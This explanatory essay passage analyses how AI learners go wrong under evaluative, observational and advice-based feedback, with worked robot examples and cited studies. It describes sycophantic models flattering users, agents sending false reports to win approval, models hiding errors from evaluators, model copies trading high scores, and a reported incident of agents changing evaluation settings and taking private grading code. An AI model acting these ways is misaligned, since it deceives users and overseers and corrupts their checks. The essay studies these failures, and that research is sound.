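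Delayed feedback helps only if the harm has had time to appear. The simulated transplant patient rated the conversation after acting on the advice, but before the missed dose could have had any serious effect. Delayed feedback also does not help if the model's answers have changed how the user judges the outcome. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues became less willing to repair a relationship after talking to a sycophantic model. If the relationship then ended, they might still have thought the advice was good.

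### Helping evaluators to see more

Evaluators can also get help from other models. Wen and colleagues list four forms: dividing a task into parts that are easier to judge, generating test cases for a program, writing critiques of an answer, and having two models debate it. When they reviewed this work in 2024, they found that most of it had not measured whether such help lets evaluators catch errors that look convincing, which are the ones that matter here.

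Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators question the model about things they did not see. This would help with the blank log if the model answered truthfully, but a model that has learned to hide errors might also learn to give reassuring answers. Occasional laborious checks, in which the evaluator sees everything, avoid this problem, but like the camera in the corridor, they work only for tasks where looking longer reveals the truth.

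Help of this kind does little to protect against flattery in personal advice, where there may be no hidden fact to uncover. The language model that Williams and colleagues used to filter conversations had access to everything the user read, but it still missed some manipulation.

### Where current models stand

The newest model that Cheng and colleagues tested for social sycophancy is OpenAI's GPT-5. Two of their examples of answers that do not flatter the user come from it, but two are too few to show how often it flatters people. The developers of the leading models have since released newer ones, so the average rates in *ELEPHANT* may be too high or too low for the models of late 2026.

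The remedies are also less well tested on leading models than on small ones. Mohsin and colleagues, like Ranaldi and Pucci, worked with models anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI's account of its changes describes new procedures but does not measure their effect.

AI agents have already interfered with the scoring process. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems. According to OpenAI, the agents changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code.

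## Which failures are specific to evaluative feedback

All three kinds of social learning can go wrong, but evaluative learning seems to carry a special risk. The argument has four steps:

1. In pure evaluative learning, the learner maximises other agents' judgements and nothing else.
2. It therefore has no separate reward that would expose a mistaken judgement.
3. A judgement can be cheap to give, and it need not match what the evaluator would do in the learner's place.
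4. So biased feedback can mislead the learner indefinitely.

Ghasemi and Crowley's proof of objective decoupling supports the conclusion, provided the bias is large enough to change which action looks best. Such a bias might persist because evaluators don't have to bear the consequences of the actions they reward.

### Do the premises hold?

A learner may treat the judgements it receives as messages instead of trying to maximise them, as the girl might when her father praises her for sharing. Ho and colleagues point out that if she never discovers what makes sharing worthwhile, the value she attaches to it will eventually fade. If her father is wrong about sharing, he therefore misleads her only for a time, but she can correct his error only because she has rewards of her own to compare with his praise.

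Many artificial learners also receive a task reward, but this doesn't help if they just add it to the feedback. If the robot adds the manager's 4 points of praise for the near office to its delivery points, it goes there and loses 2 points of task reward on every trip, even though it receives that reward each time. Keeping the two signals separate helps only if the robot can also tell which one to trust when they conflict.

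A task reward may not preserve good lessons either. In *Value Internalization* (2024), simulated learners received rewards from their environment and, for a limited time, social feedback. When the social feedback ended, a standard reinforcement learning agent unlearned its goal-directed behaviour. The paper proposes that learners build a model of their caregiver's rewards and keep using it after the feedback ends. That would solve this problem, but the learner would also keep a biased caregiver's mistakes.

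Judging usually demands less of a teacher than demonstrating. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) separates demonstrations from all other teaching signals because only a demonstration requires the teacher to perform the task. A robot that demonstrates the wrong turn loses 2 points, while a manager who presses the wrong button loses nothing. Some evaluators do give away their own points or lose reward when they punish, but this sacrifice shows only that they care about the behaviour. A manager who earns a bonus of 5 points for each delivery to the near office would gladly give up 1 point to praise it.

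The most serious objection to the argument is that a learner imitating a fixed record may also have no independent check. Suppose a log records the choices of ten robots between a good option worth 1 point and a bad one worth 0, and eight of them always chose the bad one. A learner trained on this log by behavioural cloning picks the bad option about 80% of the time and loses about 8,000 points in 10,000 steps. The learner in the earlier example lost at least 9,494 points when eight of its ten evaluators were biased. Both losses grow in proportion to time, so lasting error is not specific to evaluative feedback.

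If 80% of people favour the same mistake, a learner that clones them makes it about 80% of the time, while a learner that maximises the average score makes it almost every time. The difference grows when the learner can take actions that nobody in the log took. If no demonstrator sent a false "delivered" message, a cloned robot is unlikely to discover that sending one earns approval, but a robot that maximises approval can discover this by trial and error.

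Even this difference comes from maximising a reward rather than from evaluation itself. A learner that infers a reward from demonstrations and then maximises it can also exploit errors in what it inferred. An agent with a badly written reward function can exploit its errors too, like the boat that circled in a lagoon for points.

Unlike a log or a formula, evaluators react to the learner. They may expect more as it improves, stop commenting when satisfied, or enjoy being flattered. The failures most specific to evaluative feedback should therefore come from these reactions, and the borderline cases below mostly support this.

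### Punishments seen from outside and reactions nobody intended

A robot that watches the manager punish another robot is learning by observation, because the judgement is about the other robot's behaviour. *Social learning through prediction error in the brain* (Joiner, Piva and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar distinction. The review concentrates on learning from other individuals' actions and outcomes, and mentions a teacher's comments on a student's own essay as a different form of social learning.

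They also describe evidence that brains treat the two differently. In one experiment, rats released more dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, when they saw another rat receive a reward than when the reward went to an empty box. The response was much weaker than when they received a reward themselves.

The watching robot can inherit the manager's bias, since it learns what the manager dislikes rather than what a delivery is worth. It may also misread why the manager punished the other robot, for example if the punishment was for being late. But it receives no praise itself, so it can't repeat a loop of actions to collect more. If it also earns points for its own deliveries, a single trip may correct the mistake.

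A smile or frown that nobody meant as feedback is harder to classify. Ghasemi and Crowley require evaluative feedback to be explicit, and Ho and colleagues define it as a reward or punishment designed to change someone's behaviour. An involuntary frown meets neither requirement. But it can carry the same information as a red button, so its classification depends on how the learner uses it.

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) treat facial reactions as evidence of reward. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, but nobody told them that their reactions would be used for training. A neural network then learned to predict the taxi's rewards from the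 recordings.

In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi used their reactions to update its estimates of which objects were valuable, then acted on the most likely answer. It did better than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions. The same network could also help rank a robot arm's attempts at sorting cans, which suggests that it had learned something about faces that applies beyond the taxi task.

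This is closer to observational learning than to evaluative learning, because the taxi infers what people want instead of maximising their smiles. Its main weakness is that it can misread their reactions. A smile can mean satisfaction, amusement or frustration, it may come before or after the event that caused it, and outside a laboratory the person may be smiling at something else. Cui and colleagues also warn that people who know the system adapts to their facial expressions may change them to manipulate it. Those expressions are then deliberate feedback and can fail in the same ways as other deliberate feedback.

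People also react to language models without rating them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found feedback in more than half of users' later messages in longer conversations, but using this feedback to improve a model gave mixed results. Learning from such messages is evaluative learning in the full sense only when the learner reduces them to a score and maximises it, rather than using them as information about what went wrong in an answer.

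### Teaching by example and by advice

If the experienced robot turns right *because* a novice is watching, the novice is still learning by observation. But the experienced robot is exerting influence, whether or not it learned to, because its purpose is to change what the novice does.

Ho and colleagues cite experiments in which children copied an adult's exact actions more closely, and explored less, when the adult signalled an intention to teach. This saves time if the adult is right but makes the children less likely to discover a mistake if the adult is wrong.

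Staged demonstrations also weaken the claim that only evaluators can mislead others at little loss to themselves. A robot that benefits from having the corridor to itself could turn left once in front of a novice, losing 2 points. If the novice then avoids the corridor for a hundred trips, the robot may gain many times what it lost.

Peers that recommend actions are a different case, because they neither perform the task for the learner nor judge what it has done. Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Learning*, trained groups of agents that each worked in a separate copy of the same environment. At every step, an agent asked all the others what they would do in its place. It then followed peer j's suggestion, or its own, with probability

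e^(vⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(vₖ/τ),

where vⱼ is the agent's trust in peer j, and τ is a "temperature" that falls during training. If trust in two peers is 3 and 1, the agent follows the more trusted one 88% of the time at τ = 1 and 98% at τ = 0.5.

The agent based its trust in an adviser partly on results. After following a suggestion, it added the reward it received to the estimated value of the state it reached, then subtracted the value it would have expected from its own choice. Its trust also depended on its own estimate of the suggested action's value and on the group's shared record of advisers' results.

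When all the peers were honest, choosing whom to trust made little difference. Across four simulated movement tasks, agents that used trust scored 67.1 on a normalised scale, agents that picked suggestions at random scored 65.0, and agents that learned alone scored 59.7. In the larger of two grid worlds, random choice did better than trust (69 to 58), and both beat learning alone (32).

Trust mattered when one peer was hostile and always recommended moving away from the goal. Agents could not identify this peer from immediate rewards, because they received none until they reached the goal. But their value estimates showed that its advice led to worse places, so they learned to ignore it and still did better than an agent training alone.

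Derstroff and colleagues describe this as a form of vicarious reinforcement, but the advice is instruction, which the three-way division leaves out. The hostile peer failed because every agent kept its own task reward and could test each adviser against it. If the peers had supplied the reward as well as the advice, the agents could not have detected the deception in this way.

### Gifts, flattery and mutual scoring

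A gift can be both payment and praise, and the learner should respond differently to each. Suppose a delivery to the near office is worth 1 point and one to the far office is worth 3, and the manager gives the robot 3 points for going to the near office. If those points are real income for the robot's owner, the near trip is worth 4, so the robot should make it. If the points only express approval, the near trip is still worth 1, and a robot that makes it to get the points earns 2 less than it would have at the far office.

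As with the fining beam, the recipient is learning from evaluation, while the giver may be learning social influence. Payment may teach less than praise that the learner internalizes. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which children seemed to adopt their mothers' rules more when discipline was mild and sparse than when they needed constant rewards and punishments. It is unclear which caused which, since children who already accept a rule need less discipline.

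A model that learns to please its evaluators combines evaluative learning with social influence, and this kind of sycophancy requires both. A model that cannot affect what its evaluators see or believe can still learn their biases, but not how to manipulate the evaluators. An agent that seeks influence but is not scored by its listeners has no reason to flatter them unless flattery increases its task reward, as lying about rock, paper and scissors did.

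When two copies of a model learn from each other's scores, they are likely to make such similar mistakes that they count as little more than one judge. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives some evidence of this. Using feedback from real conversations made a model 16–27% more likely to fix the problem the user had raised. Yet when a model could not fix an answer without that feedback, a strong AI judge often failed to recognise the corrected version as better.

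The copies might also learn to trade high scores. If each gives higher scores after receiving them, both can reach the maximum without improving their work. This resembles cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, except that here cooperation defeats the purpose of the scores. Telling it apart from real improvement would require an outside check.

### Roles that combine

These cases are easier to understand if we treat the three kinds of learning as roles that one interaction can combine, rather than as exclusive classes. Najar and Chetouani similarly note that human teaching is commonly divided into advice, evaluative feedback and demonstration, but that these categories overlap in practice. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* reports that people teaching norms to a simulated robot naturally mixed instructions with feedback, depending on how skilled the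 robot seemed and how its learning progressed.

The best way to predict what may go wrong is therefore to ask which roles each agent has and whether the learner has an independent reward. Some failures, like flattery, require a combination of roles. For example, a staged demonstration can mislead only if the demonstrator seeks influence and the learner copies.

### Treating everything as evidence about reward

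A rival view puts less weight on these roles. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behaviour as evidence about a hidden reward. Each piece of behaviour is a choice c from a set of options C. A *grounding function* ψ translates every option into something the robot could do, so that the option has a reward. The model assumes that people pick better options more often:

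P(c | r, C) = e^(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β·r(ψ(c′))),

where r is a possible reward function, the sum is over all options c′ in C, and β measures how reliably people choose the best one. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out which reward functions would make the observed choice likely.

| Behaviour | Options the person had | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every route they could have shown | The route they showed |
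| Comparison | The two routes on offer | The route they preferred |
| Praise or criticism | +1 or −1 | +1 stands for what the robot did, −1 for what the person expected it to do |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Off means the robot stays where it is, and doing nothing means it carries on |

In a simple case, a demonstration and a criticism provide the same evidence. Suppose the delivery robot assigns probability 0.5 to the far office being worth 3 points and the near one 1, and 0.5 to the reverse, and β is 1. If a person demonstrates the trip to the far office, the probability that the far office is better rises to 0.88. It also rises to 0.88 if the robot instead goes to the near office and a manager who expected it at the far one presses the red button.

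This view lets a robot combine different kinds of evidence in one calculation and ask for whichever kind it would learn most from. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were best when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better for later refinements. The robot can also learn from a person's choice of feedback, because someone who switches it off could have corrected it instead. Even a reward function written by a designer becomes evidence about what the designer wanted, so the robot can remain uncertain about what that was.

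The main weakness is the assumption that people's choices roughly follow the hidden reward. If eight of ten people choose the near office although the far one is better, each choice multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen office by e², or about 7.4. With six more choices for the near office than the far one, the robot gives the wrong answer odds of about 163,000 to 1. The calculation treats the choices as independent given the reward, so it counts a shared bias as overwhelming evidence.

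The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. If a person took the near route because the corridor was blocked, but the robot thinks it was open, the robot will conclude that the near office is better. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They also accept that a wrong model of people could lead the robot to a worse reward function than one a designer would have written by hand, and that their approach will not fit every type of feedback.

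Social influence fits the model least well. When the delivery robot waits so that the other robot goes ahead, the other robot's reaction may reveal something about its own goals, but it matters to the delivery robot mainly because it clears the corridor. The model also doesn't naturally account for a manager who presses buttons to earn a bonus, or for a learner that changes what its evaluators believe. The model is good for combining honest evidence, but the three roles are more useful for finding out why evidence may be misleading.

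### The failures compared

The table covers each role separately. "Specific" means only one role produces the failure, and "shared" means at least two do. The entries for social influence also cover agents that receive a bonus for influence itself.

| Failure | Observational learning | Social influence | Evaluative learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting error from a shared bias | Shared: a learner without its own reward copies the majority's mistake | Absent: the other agents do not supply the goal | Shared: the majority's mistake becomes the goal |
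| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | Shared: a learner can exploit errors in a reward it has inferred | Shared: blocking a corridor at random earns an influence bonus | Shared: the learner finds whatever scores well |
| Reward cycles | Absent: a demonstration does not pay the learner for each step | Shared: an agent can collect an influence bonus in a loop | Shared: praise for each step adds up |
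| Unlearning good behaviour when others fall silent | Absent: a missing demonstration does not count against an action | Absent: if others stop reacting, the action no longer influences them | Specific: the learner may treat silence as a score of zero |
| Standards that rise with the learner's skill | Absent: a fixed record does not depend on who watches it | Absent: a reaction is not a grade | Specific: the same action can earn praise early and criticism later |
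| Manipulating other agents | Absent: copying does not require changing anyone | Shared: a false message can pay off in the task | Shared: flattery can raise the score directly |
| Herding | Specific: copied choices add no new evidence | Absent: the agent is not copying a crowd | Absent: evaluators who copy one another's scores are themselves learning by observation |
| Copying an action for which the learner has no reason | Specific: an action does not show why the demonstrator chose it | Absent: the agent learns from the effects of its own actions | Absent: the judgement is about the learner's own action |
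| Knowledge that goes out of date | Shared: a demonstrator's old route may now be blocked | Shared: others may learn to ignore the agent | Shared: evaluators may change their minds |
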